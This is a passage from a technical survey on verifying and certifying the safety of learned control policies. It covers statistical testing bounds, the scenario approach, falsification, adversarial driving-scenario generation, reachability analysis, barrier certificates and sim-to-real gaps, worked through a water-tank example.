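Even the hundredth test is only three times as long as an uncorrected one, which adds little to a training run of thousands of processor-hours. If the designers set a maximum of 20 tests in advance, they can divide δ equally among them, and 757 runs per test are enough. Paccagnan and colleagues add error probabilities in the same way when they choose among many designs, and also find that this hardly affects the final bound.

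Another option is to put no limit on testing within the loop and then test the final policy once on 459 new scenarios. This keeps the test at its original length, but a failure has to end the project or count against the error allowance. If the designers retrain the policy and test it again, they are back to repeated testing.

Restarting the count after a failure without changing the policy is worse still. A policy with a violation probability of exactly 1% will eventually produce 459 successes in a row by luck, after about 10,000 runs on average. Budde and colleagues warn of a related error in methods that estimate a probability by recalculating the confidence interval after every run and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough. Because the stopping point depends on the data, the interval can miss the true value more often than its confidence level allows.

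### Guarantees from the training scenarios

SMC-ES uses the scenarios in Σ only for training and draws new ones for each test. The scenario approach instead derives the guarantee from the training scenarios. The control theorists Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed this approach from the 2000s on.

Suppose an engineer has to choose only one number, the height of the tank's wall. The engineer simulates 459 random scenarios and builds the wall to the highest level the water reaches in any of them. Let h be the lowest height that the water exceeds in at most 1% of scenarios. The wall can be lower than h only if the water stayed below h in all 459 scenarios, which has a probability of at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, less than 1%. The engineer can therefore be 99% confident, without a separate test, that the water overflows the wall in at most 1% of scenarios.

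This works because a single scenario, the one with the highest water, determines the height. Removing any lower one would leave the wall unchanged. When a designer chooses d parameters and the problem is convex, at most d scenarios determine the best solution in this way. A problem is convex if any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable and no mixture costs more than the corresponding average of the two costs. A standard form of the result states that with confidence 1 − β, the optimal solution has a violation probability of at most ε if the number of scenarios satisfies

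N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

Here β serves the same purpose as δ does in a test. With ε = β = 1%, the formula requires 2,922 scenarios for ten parameters and 1,122 for one. The figure for one parameter is higher than the 459 for the wall because the formula is a simplified bound.

For a network with 100,000 parameters, the formula gives about 20 million scenarios, compared with 459 for a separate test. Even 20 million scenarios would not give a valid guarantee, because training a neural network is not a convex problem. One drone policy may pass a tower on the left and another on the right, while a network with parameters halfway between theirs flies into it. Without convexity, d no longer limits the number of scenarios that determine the solution. The theorem also doesn't apply if training stops at a network that is not optimal.

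Paccagnan and colleagues, two of whom are Campi and Garatti, remove both restrictions. Their method, Pick-to-Learn, works with any training algorithm and starts from a fixed collection of N scenarios:

1. Start with an initial policy and an empty training list T.
2. Check the policy on every scenario that is not in T.
3. If it violates a constraint in any of them, add the worst one to T, train on T and return to step 2.
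4. If there are no violations outside T, stop.

Both Pick-to-Learn and SMC-ES train on their own failures. But SMC-ES draws new scenarios for every test, while Pick-to-Learn returns to the same collection and bases its guarantee on how few of them it needed. The final policy satisfies the constraints in all N − k scenarios outside T, where k is the length of T, even though it did not train on them. They therefore work partly like test scenarios. They are weaker evidence than new ones, since the method looked at them while deciding what to add to T, and the bound has to allow for this. With confidence 1 − δ, the violation probability is at most the value of ε between k/N and 1 that solves

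(δ/N) Σ [(m choose k) / (N choose k)] (1 − ε)^(−(N−m)) = 1,

where m runs from k to N − 1.

The number of network parameters does not appear in this equation. If δ is 1% and training needs only 10 scenarios, a collection of about 2,500 is enough for a limit of 1%, whether the network has a hundred parameters or a million. If training needs 100 scenarios, the collection must contain about 14,000. The user learns k only at the end, so they cannot know beforehand how strong the certificate will be.

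Picking the worst scenario requires a measure of how badly the policy fails. Paccagnan and colleagues suggest the duration of the violation or the largest distance beyond the limit, and the violation cost would also work. They assume that no two scenarios tie, but ties are common when the measure is a count of unsafe steps and rare when it is a sum of violations.

In an extended version of the method, the user can stop training before the policy succeeds in every remaining scenario. The same equation then applies, with k equal to the length of T plus the number of scenarios outside T in which the policy still fails. Such a policy is unsafe under the zero-violation standard, but its violation probability still has a valid upper limit.

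Other guarantees based on training data suit the definition less well. Bounds based on the complexity of the whole class of possible networks, as measured by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension for example, are often too loose to be useful. PAC-Bayes bounds can be informative for neural networks, but they typically apply to a policy drawn at random from a distribution, while the zero-violation standard applies to a single deterministic policy.

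When scenarios come from a simulator, a separate test is the better choice, because 459 new ones are easy to generate and the result does not depend on how training went. Pick-to-Learn is more useful when each scenario is a recording of real weather or traffic, because setting aside 459 of 500 recorded storms for a test, for example, would leave only 41 for training.

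## Searching for a violating scenario and proving there is none

Random testing would need 50 billion runs on average to find a violation by the tank's policy at H = 11. An engineer who suspects that the worst scenario has an upward push at every step can find one in a single run, with eleven upward pushes. This deliberate search for a violation is called falsification. If it finds nothing, the policy may still be unsafe, and only an argument that covers every scenario can show that it is safe.

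### Climbing towards a violation

Falsification turns testing into an optimisation problem, which is to maximise the violation cost

C(π, x₀, w, H) over all (x₀, w) ∈ Env

A positive value in any scenario shows that the policy is unsafe, because that scenario is a counterexample. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) states the same problem for self-driving cars as a search for the scenario with the greatest loss. It counts Breach and S-TaLiRo, two tools that search for counterexamples to formally specified requirements, among the early forms of this search.

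The violation cost itself is a poor guide for the search. For the tank at H = 11 it is zero in all but two of the 177,147 disturbance sequences, so nearly every small change to a scenario leaves it at zero. Search tools therefore use a robustness score, which also measures how close a safe run came to failing. For the tank it is the smallest distance to either limit:

ρ = min over t of min{8 − x(t+1), x(t+1) − 2}

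The score is negative exactly when the run violates a constraint, and the search tries to make it as low as possible. A very simple search is enough here:

1. Start at a level of 5 with eleven calm steps, which gives ρ = 3.
2. Try every change to a single disturbance. There are eleven steps with two other values each, so this takes 22 runs. Any single upward push lowers ρ to 1.8.
3. Keep one such push and try all 22 changes again. The best is now a second upward push next to the first, with ρ = 1.6.
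4. Continue in the same way. Each round adds a push to the run and lowers ρ by 0.2.

After eleven rounds, or 242 runs, the water is at 8.2 and ρ is −0.2.

The method works because every step towards the failure improves the score. It would not find the fault in the pump that misbehaves only at a starting level of exactly 5.5, because the score at 5.49 does not indicate that a failure is nearby.

### Training an opponent

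Adaptive stress testing treats the choice of disturbances as a decision problem. A second learner picks the disturbance at each step, and its environment is the controlled system, including the policy. According to Do and colleagues, the method uses tree search or deep reinforcement learning to find likely failures. Usually, the learner's reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

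With a horizon of 20 steps, the learner receives a reward of ln 0.8 = −0.22 for a calm step in the tank and ln 0.1 = −2.30 for a push. Its best strategy is eleven pushes in a row and nine calm steps. A break in the run would let the pump remove a full unit, and the learner would need five more pushes to make up for it. An engineer learns from this that the most likely failure comes from eleven pushes in a row, and can ask whether the weather or the plumbing ever produces such a run.

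A learner trained only to maximize its reward may keep finding the same few failures. Do and colleagues add that it may exploit loopholes in the simulator, and that two crashes with the same score can have different causes. For example, one driving policy may detect an oncoming car too late, while another attends to the wrong part of the road. They therefore examine which parts of the image influenced the policy before they generate new scenarios.

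### Estimating a tiny probability

Importance sampling uses the same idea of making failures common, but corrects for it afterwards, so the result is an estimate of the violation probability. Let p(ω) be the probability of scenario ω under the environment model and q(ω) its probability under a distribution that favors failures. The tester draws N scenarios from q and computes

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[C(ωᵢ) > 0] × p(ωᵢ)/q(ωᵢ)

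The bracket equals 1 if scenario i contains a violation and 0 otherwise. A scenario that q makes a thousand times more common gets a weight of one thousandth, so the average is correct in expectation as long as q can produce every scenario that contains a violation.

Suppose the tester raises the probability of an upward push from 0.1 to 0.8. The chance of eleven in a row is then 0.8¹¹, or 8.6%, and each overflow has a weight of (0.1/0.8)¹¹ = 1.16 × 10⁻¹⁰. In 1,000 runs the tank overflows about 86 times, and the estimated overflow probability is close to the true value of 10⁻¹¹, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain random testing would need roughly ten trillion runs for the same accuracy.

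But the violation probability is 2 × 10⁻¹¹, because the tank can also run too low. The new distribution makes eleven downward pushes no more common than before, so 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain none. The tester sees a stable estimate that is half the true value. Tossing a coin before each run to decide which direction to favor would fix this, but only a tester who already knows about both kinds of failure would think of it.

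In road traffic, searching for violations can make testing much faster. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, report that Waymo's cars drive an average of 210,000 kilometers before an accident. They cite earlier work in which traffic trained to act adversarially sped up evaluation by several orders of magnitude.

### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

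A search that finds no failure in 459 runs gives no upper bound on the probability of a violation, as the same number of random tests would, because its runs are not independent draws from the environment model. The search may still be better evidence in practice than the random tests if it has found failures in similar policies.

A search can, however, prove that a policy is safe if it tries every scenario. The tank's pump brings any starting level between 4 and 6 to exactly 5, so the starting level does not affect what follows. Simulating all 59,049 disturbance sequences of length ten from one starting level would therefore prove that the policy is safe at H = 10.

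When there are too many scenarios to test them all, engineers measure coverage by dividing the scenario space into cells and reporting how many contain at least one test. The result depends heavily on how they choose the cells. For the tank, a cell could be a combination of disturbances at two particular steps. A set of 27 well-chosen sequences covers every such combination for every pair of the eleven steps, but can still miss both sequences that fail.

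*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each moment of a simulated drive by the risk to the car under test and by whether a collision is still physically avoidable. Its Gap Coverage Score measures how well the method covers the region where a crash is avoidable but the driving policy fails. In the red-light task, the full method scored 0.209, while versions using only one of the two signals scored 0.096 and 0.084.

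Other studies measure how varied the failures are. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, report that the impact points around the car had a spread of 86.2° with their method and 29.9° with an older one that places the other vehicle at random. Such figures are useful for comparing generators, but they don't measure what share of all failures a generator has found, because the total is unknown.

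### Crashing simulated cars

Driving is where researchers have tried these searches most, and four recent methods look for trouble in different ways.

*ScenePilot* trains another vehicle to endanger the car under test. It uses braking distances and room to steer to calculate whether a collision is still avoidable. When a collision becomes almost unavoidable, the training signal switches from encouraging danger to encouraging the other vehicle to restore a way out. This keeps most scenarios solvable. Averaged over eight traffic situations and three learned controllers, 89.3% of runs ended in a collision. But these controllers are weak, since they receive only four numbers, such as the car's speed and whether there is a vehicle ahead. In a left-turn task, more capable driving systems, including the CARLA simulator's Autopilot, crashed in 11% to 16% of the scenarios, although a rule-based one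 crashed in 77%.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a method that changes the path of another vehicle in recorded traffic. Nie and colleagues train one generator to produce more aggressive paths and another to produce more realistic ones. They then blend the two networks' parameters, so a tester can choose the mixture without retraining. At the most aggressive setting, 76% of the scenarios caused a crash when the tested car replayed its recorded path, compared with 28% when a trained policy was driving and could react.

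ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), sets up a game in which the attacker gains whatever reward the driver loses, so the attacker can also look for failures other than collisions, such as a car stalling at a junction. A trained driver crashed in 16.8% of replayed traffic scenes and in 40.7% of ADV-0's versions of those scenes.

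Kim and Choi's method, COSTER, places a new vehicle in contact with the tested car and works backwards to reconstruct how that vehicle could have got there. It turned 74% of ordinary recorded scenes into collisions, while two methods that alter vehicles already in the scene did so for about 9%.

All four studies then trained drivers on the scenarios they had found:

| Method | Test scenarios | Collision rate without this training | With it |
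|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Its own | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| ADV-0 | Average of five sets | 0.320 | 0.240 |
| COSTER | Difficult real traffic | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| ScenePilot | Generated, on unseen routes | 0.854 | 0.072 |

The improvements are real, but none of these drivers is close to zero violations. ScenePilot's improvement is the largest, but its policy initially crashed in most tests, and Ruan and colleagues trained a separate version for each of the eight traffic situations. Four versions had no collisions in about 40 test cases each. Even if those cases were drawn at random, 40 runs without a violation would only show, with 99% confidence, that the violation probability is below about 11%.

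Training on hard scenarios can also make a driver worse. In Kim and Choi's comparison, training on scenarios from the older method with random placement raised the collision rate in difficult traffic from 0.32 to 0.38. The added vehicle left the road in 62% of that method's scenarios, so the driver may have learned to handle events that do not happen. Similarly, in ADV-0, the driver learned less when the attacker nearly always chose the worst available path than when the attacker varied its choices.

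Nie and colleagues tested each trained driver on several generators' scenarios. CAT is an earlier generator that picks paths likely to end in a collision. The table gives collision rates:

| Trained on | Tested on SAGE | Tested on CAT | Tested on rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.31 | 0.307 | 0.334 |
| CAT | 0.37 | 0.298 | 0.389 |
| Rule-based attacks | 0.33 | 0.348 | 0.293 |
| Recorded traffic only | 0.44 | 0.454 | 0.461 |

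Each driver did best against the generator it had trained on. Much of what the SAGE-trained driver learned carried over to CAT's scenarios, where its collision rate was 0.307, compared with 0.298 for the CAT-trained driver. But a falling collision rate on one generator's scenarios partly measures how well the driver has adapted to that generator, so a final search should use a different generator.

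ADV-0 also includes a theorem that guarantees a minimum average reward in real traffic. This minimum falls as the attacker's behavior diverges from ordinary traffic. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reduction is 140 times the largest possible value times the square root of the divergence. The minimum is therefore positive only if the divergence is below about 0.00005, and even then individual crashes are possible because the guarantee covers only the average.

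### An attacker can run the same search

A low violation probability gives little protection against an attacker who can search a simulator for a failing scenario and then bring it about. Making failures rarer reduces the chance of an accidental one, but it hardly slows a search guided by a robustness score. If a policy fails in 1% of scenarios, random sampling finds a failure after 100 runs on average. For the tank, where the probability is 2 × 10⁻¹¹, the simple search described above needs 242 runs.

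Li and colleagues separate deliberate attacks on a car's perception from natural changes such as fog, motion blur and overexposed cameras. The attacks include printed patches, painted textures, and light from a projector or laser, which needs no physical access to the target. They test the whole driving system as well as its image recognition, because a misread sign does not always cause an accident.

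Under the zero-violation definition, a false reading counts as another disturbance. Suppose the tank's pushes are at most 1.0 and an attacker can lower the gauge's readings by up to b. The pump can then bring the water to a true level of 5 + b, and a push can raise it to 6 + b. The tank is safe against overflow if and only if b is at most 2. The engineer has to assume a limit on what the attacker can do, and then show that no attack within that limit leads to a violation.

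### Following every level at once

Reachability analysis computes the set of all states the system can be in after each step. For the tank this takes only two numbers per step, the lowest and the highest possible level:

| Step | Range after the pump acts | Range after the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.8 to 6.2 |
| 2 | 4.8 to 5.2 | 3.6 to 6.4 |
| 3 | 4.6 to 5.4 | 3.4 to 6.6 |
| … | … | … |
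| 10 | 3.2 to 6.8 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| 11 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 1.8 to 8.2 |

The first ten rows prove that the policy is safe at H = 10. They replace 59,049 simulations and also cover disturbances between the three values in the model, such as 0.7.

The calculation is exact because the tank is simple. For most systems, the reachable set has a complicated shape, so tools enclose it in a larger set that is easier to handle. If the larger set contains no violating state, neither does the reachable set, but a violating state in the larger set may be one that the system can never reach.

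Treating the tank's level and the pump's action as independent produces a false alarm at the first step. The level is between 4 and 6 and the action is between −1 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives 3 to 7. A disturbance of up to 1.2 widens this to 1.8 to 8.2, which extends beyond the limits. But this range includes cases that never happen, such as the pump adding water when the level is 6, because the action depends on the level.

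One remedy is to split the starting range into pieces. In a piece 0.1 wide, the level and the action each vary by only 0.1, and the calculated range after the first step narrows to between 3.7 and 6.3. This takes 20 pieces for one state variable, but dividing twelve variables the same way would take 20¹².

Another approach is to track how the action depends on the level. If we write the level as 5 + e, with e between −1 and 1, then the action is −e and the sum is exactly 5. Many tools use zonotopes, which are sets described by a center and several such shared terms. Taylor models do something similar with polynomials.

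### Bounding a neural network layer by layer

The tank's policy can be written as a small neural network with two hidden neurons:

u = max{0, 6 − x} − max{0, 4 − x} − 1

At a level of 5.5 this gives 0.5 − 0 − 1 = −0.5, as before. After the first step, the level x is between 3.8 and 6.2. A tool that passes ranges through the network one layer at a time computes a range of 0 to 2.2 for the first neuron's output and 0 to 0.2 for the second's. From these it computes a range of −1.2 to 1.2 for u, although the pump can't exceed 1. Combined with the range of x, this would again cause a false alarm.

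Better tools enclose each neuron between two straight lines, which keeps the connection to x:

- 6 − x ≤ max{0, 6 − x} ≤ (11/12)(6.2 − x)
- 0 ≤ max{0, 4 − x} ≤ (1/12)(6.2 − x)

Putting these bounds into the formula for u and adding x gives

5 − (6.2 − x)/12 ≤ x + u ≤ 4.683 + x/12

The left side has a minimum of 4.8, at x = 3.8, and the right side has a maximum of 5.2, at x = 6.2. These are the ends of the exact range in the second row of the table. For larger networks, the lines leave some slack in every layer, and the slack accumulates.

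A tool can remove the slack at one neuron by treating inputs above and below zero as separate cases. With n undecided neurons, this can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations, and verifying a neural network is NP-complete. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists several other approaches, including logical constraint solvers and mixed-integer programming.

Much of this research concerns networks on their own. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes such open-loop problems, such as checking whether a noisy image keeps its label, from closed-loop ones, in which the network controls a moving system. The benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) are again open-loop. A proof that the pump's network never outputs more than 1 does not establish whether the tank overflows.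 In a closed loop, each step's output affects the next step's input, so any slack also accumulates over time.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids following the system step by step. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state, so every run begins in the region where B is nonnegative.
2. If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(φ(x, π(x), w)) ≥ 0 for every disturbance w in the model, so no run leaves this region.
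3. B(x) < 0 for every state that violates a constraint, so the region contains no violation.

Together they prove safety at every horizon, because the region is an invariant set. For the tank, B(x) = 1 − (x − 5)² works when each push w has size at most 1.0. B is nonnegative for levels between 4 and 6. From any of these levels, the next level is 5 + w, where B equals 1 − w², which is at least zero.

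With pushes of 1.2, B could fall to 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, and no other function can work either, because no policy keeps this tank safe forever. A barrier that depends on time can still prove safety for ten steps:

B(x, t) = 1 + 0.2t − |x − 5|

The permitted distance from the middle grows by 0.2 per step and reaches 3, the distance to the limits, at t = 10.

The hard part is finding B and checking the second condition for every state and disturbance. If B is a neural network, as it often is for larger systems, checking it is another verification problem. Failing to find a barrier does not prove that the policy is unsafe.

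### Using a sampled barrier to choose scenarios

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) check barriers on sampled runs instead of proving them. They first train a policy in the usual way. A second network compresses the images the policy receives into short lists of numbers. In this compressed space, they fit two linear barriers, one strict and one lenient, to 1,000 sampled runs. States that only the lenient barrier accepts are "tentatively unsafe", and training continues from starting states that tend to lead to them.

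The method also calculates a lower and an upper limit on the violation probability, using a theorem from the scenario approach:

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Then more ordinary training | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| Then curriculum adversarial training | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Then Prashant and Easwaran's method | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

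Focusing training on doubtful states clearly helped more than additional ordinary training. The upper limits are still far above the 1% limit that a policy can get by passing 459 random runs. The lower limits are less trustworthy, because when the barrier has at least two parameters, Prashant and Easwaran's formula gives a positive number even if no sampled run fails. The guarantee also assumes that runs after deployment follow the same distribution as the sampled ones, so it doesn't hold against an attacker.

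### How large a system the tools can handle

The best recent comparison for closed loops is a friendly competition whose results Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, published in July 2026. Four tools tried twelve benchmark problems. None of the controllers had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. The table shows some of the results for the three tools that attempted the most problems:

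| Problem | State variables | Duration | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proof, 3 s | Proof, 3 s | Proof, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | No answer | Proof, 67 s | Proof, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proof, 33 s | Proof, 3,466 s | No answer |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No answer | Not reported | No answer |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violation, 7 s | Violation, 6 s | Violation, 2 s |

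The difficulty of proving safety does not depend only on the number of state variables. Docking has just four state variables and simple dynamics, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure of the reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove safety after the range of starting speeds was halved. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach succeeded only with starting positions and speeds within 0.004 of zero instead of 0.4.

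CROWN-Reach handled the quadrotor by splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. The problem is also easier than it sounds, because the drone always starts level and without rotating, and there is no wind. The simulated Humanoid that Curcio and colleagues certified by random testing would be much harder to verify this way, because its policy takes hundreds of numbers as input and its feet repeatedly make and break contact with the ground.

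Designers can train a controller so that it is easier to prove safe. One navigation task has two controllers of the same size, one trained on individual states, as is usual, and the other on whole sets of states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first safe and 2.3 seconds to prove the second.

Whether a system is proved safe can depend on which disturbances the proof covers, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance problem. Networks advise the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply. For a starting climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, two tools proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Under the zero-violation standard, the pilot's choice is a disturbance, so this system is unsafe.

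### What each method returns

| Method | If it encounters a violation | If it encounters none |
|---|---|---|
| Directed search | A counterexample | No answer |
| Simulation of every scenario in a finite model | A counterexample | A proof |
| Reachability analysis | An alarm, which may be false | A proof |
| Barrier certificate | No answer | A proof |

In practice, the methods are used together. CORA first simulates random runs and attempts a proof of safety only if none of them violates a constraint. If one does, CORA computes bounds guaranteed to contain the exact version of that single run, because numerical errors in the simulation could produce a violation that does not occur in the model.

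A proof also depends on every assumption of the model. Three of the tools modeled a pendulum controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. They proved that it brings the pendulum into its permitted range within half a second and keeps it there for the next half second. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a run from one corner of the starting set in which the pendulum reaches the range too late. Sasaki and colleagues attribute such differences to the two ways of modeling the feedback.

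## When the environment model differs from the world

If no disturbance exceeds 1.0 in either direction, the tank's policy provably keeps the water level between 4 and 6 forever. The proof covers only the modelled tank, so it stays correct even if real disturbances exceed 1.0. But if they reach 1.2, the real tank can overflow at step 11.

### Four kinds of error

An environment model can leave out scenarios that occur in the world, give scenarios the wrong probabilities, or predict the wrong next state. The constraints can also fail to cover harms that people care about.

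| Error | Example for the tank | Zero violations in every real scenario | Statistical certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing scenarios | Real pushes reach 1.2 | No longer guaranteed | Weakened by the probability of the missing scenarios |
| Wrong probabilities | Pushes come in long spells | Still guaranteed | Weakened |
| Wrong dynamics | The pump moves 0.9 units instead of 1 | No longer guaranteed | May fail completely |
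| Wrong constraint | The pump drains a pond that nobody included | Guaranteed, but beside the point | Valid, but beside the point |

If the model contains every scenario that can really happen, a zero-violation guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are wrong, but wrong probabilities can make a statistical certificate false. If pushes of 1.2 come in spells instead of independently, the tank's violation probability at H = 11 rises to about 7%, so a 1% certificate that is correct for the model would be false for the real tank.

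An error in the dynamics can often count as a disturbance. Suppose the pump moves at most 0.9 units and the pushes are at most 1.0. At a level of 6 the policy orders the removal of 1 unit, the pump removes 0.9, and a push adds 1. The next level is 6.1, exactly as if a perfect pump had met a push of 1.1. In general, the engineer can define the disturbance as whatever the model fails to explain:

w(t) = x(t+1) − x(t) − u(t)

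The proof holds for the real tank as long as this number stays between −1.0 and 1.0, whether it comes from rain, a worn pump or a leak. If it reaches 1.1, the tank can overflow at step 21. Something similar happened to the certified quadrotor controller that Curcio, Cao and Caccamo flew in front of a fan, because its proof covered a linear model without wind.

No such rewriting rescues a wrong constraint. The pond runs dry in simulation too, but the violation cost stays at zero.

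### Adding the error to the certificate

Let P be the model's distribution over scenarios and Q the real one. Their total variation distance η is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of scenarios. Let B be the set of scenarios in which the policy violates a constraint. If the policy's violation probability in the model is at most ε, then

Q(B) ≤ P(B) + η ≤ ε + η

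With ε = 1% and η = 3%, the real violation probability is at most 4%. A policy that is safe in every modelled scenario has P(B) = 0, so its real violation probability is at most η. It reaches this bound in the worst case, for example when the model omits a storm that occurs in 3% of real runs and always floods the tank. Usually it is far lower, because most of the misjudged probability falls on harmless scenarios.

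Distributionally robust verification does this calculation in reverse, requiring a policy to pass under every distribution within a distance η of the model. If the limit in the real world is 1% and η = 0.5%, the policy has to meet a limit of 0.5% in the model, which takes 919 simulated runs without a failure instead of 459. If η is 1% or more, no number of simulated runs is enough.

Finding η is difficult. At H = 11 the tank has 177,147 possible disturbance sequences, and without further assumptions, estimating all their probabilities accurately would take more real runs than there are sequences. Checking only for missing scenarios is easier. If 459 real runs contain nothing outside the model, the missing scenarios have a total probability of at most 1%, with 99% confidence. But an engineer who can do 459 real runs could use them to test the policy directly.

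Deploying the policy can also change η. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of people who drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to the cars. A million safe test miles would then be weaker evidence that the next million will be safe.

### Errors that build up

Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the real distribution of the next state is within q of the model's. One can then generate a real and a modelled run side by side so that they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − q. They agree over the whole horizon with probability at least (1 − q)^H, and in that case the policy has the same violation cost in both. The distance between the distributions of complete runs is therefore at most 1 − (1 − q)^H:

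| Error per step, q | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Dalrymple and colleagues give the same formula for a policy with a proof of safety over n steps. For the simulated walking robots, whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps, keeping the total below 1% would require a model that is wrong at most once in 100,000 steps.

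Deploying a system for short periods and verifying it again between them reduces the total risk only if the engineers use each pause to compare the model with what happened and correct it. Without those corrections, a hundred periods of ten steps carry the same total risk as one run of 1,000 steps.

Total variation distance also overstates small errors in continuous quantities. If the model predicts a level of exactly 6.20 and the real level is 6.21, the distance is 1 because the two distributions don't overlap, even though the difference is harmless. It is better to bound the size of such errors and treat them as disturbances.

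### Widening the set of disturbances

The simplest protection is to allow for larger disturbances than anyone has measured, but then a safe policy may not exist. With a pump capacity of 1, the tank can be guaranteed safe forever against disturbances of up to 1.0. The guarantee lasts only 40 steps if disturbances can reach 1.05, and 20 steps if they can reach 1.1, which is less than a day if each step is an hour. An engineer who wants a permanent guarantee with that 10% margin needs a bigger pump.

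Measuring the gap avoids some of this guesswork. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) compare a simple formula for how a small wheeled robot moves with a detailed simulator. They run many combinations of state and command in the simulator, 1,000 times each, and fit a function that bounds the difference between the formula's prediction and the simulator's average. They then design the controller for the formula plus this bounded error.

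The controller from their earlier method, which ignored the randomness in the simulator, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. The new controller hit none in 1,000 runs from the same point. That result alone is enough to conclude, with 99% confidence, that the new controller's probability of violating a constraint from that point is below about 0.5% in the simulator.

The theorem behind the controller covers only the robot's average path, and holds with a probability of 95.95%. This is much weaker than a violation cost of zero in every scenario, because an average path can clear an obstacle that some individual runs hit. The bound is also puzzling because it allows an error of 0.112 in each position coordinate per step of 0.01 seconds, although the robot moves at most 0.01 in that time. If such an error always pointed the same way, it would overpower the controller, as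 a push of 1.2 overpowers the pump. The comparison is between a formula and a simulator, and Sangeerth and colleagues plan to measure the gap between simulator and hardware in future work.

### Randomised simulators

Domain randomisation, which varies masses, friction and other parameters during training, often helps, but the environment model still has no scenario with a robot heavier than any in the simulator. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) states that neither randomisation nor its more pessimistic variants certify that a particular policy is safe in a particular place. Methods that optimise against a set of possible dynamics do give guarantees, but only for the set the designer assumed.

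Training a policy with domain randomisation does not guarantee that it will succeed, even inside the simulator. All the comparison policies that failed Curcio, Cao and Caccamo's sampling test had been trained this way.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

If real trials are possible but expensive, a few can correct the results of many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robot arms. They recreate each real setup in the simulator, with the same object in the same position, and compare the two results.

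Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. Engineers then run the real robot in 40 of the same setups, where it succeeds 30 times and the simulated robot succeeds 34 times. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points in these setups, so the corrected estimate is 70%. The real trials alone would have given a higher estimate, 75%, because the 40 setups were easier than average.

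With a good physics simulator, the method needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials for a confidence interval of similar width. The reduction depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes, and Badithela and colleagues include a case where simulation differed too much from the hardware to help.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, object that exact pairs are often impractical. They also criticise an earlier approach that adds an assumed gap to a bound from simulation, since the result is wrong if the assumption is wrong and loose if the assumption is cautious. Their own method uses simulators only to decide how to bet on real trials:

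1. Take a claim to be tested, such as "the violation probability is μ", and start with a capital of 1.
2. Before each real trial, choose a stake λ with the help of the simulators.
3. After the trial, multiply the capital by 1 + λ(y − μ), where y is 1 if there was a violation and 0 otherwise.
4. Reject the claim if the capital ever reaches 100.

If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the capital reaches 100 with probability at most 1%. The values of μ for which the capital has not reached 100 form a 99% confidence interval. A bad simulator leads to bad bets, which widen the interval but never invalidate it. The engineer may also look at the results after every trial and stop at any time.

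Chen and Weng tested the method at 95% confidence on artificial data and on results from three real robots. Their intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. They were 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer, and 10% narrower with fewer than ten. Even a deliberately biased set of simulators narrowed the intervals by 23% on average, but with a spread of 60 percentage points, so it sometimes made them wider.

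These gains apply to average performance and do not help prove that violations are rare. Showing with 99% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1% still takes 459 real trials without a violation, because a simulator that might be wrong cannot replace any of them. The betting method gives the same number. With the largest possible stake, each safe trial multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − μ), and for μ = 1% the capital passes 100 at the 459th trial.

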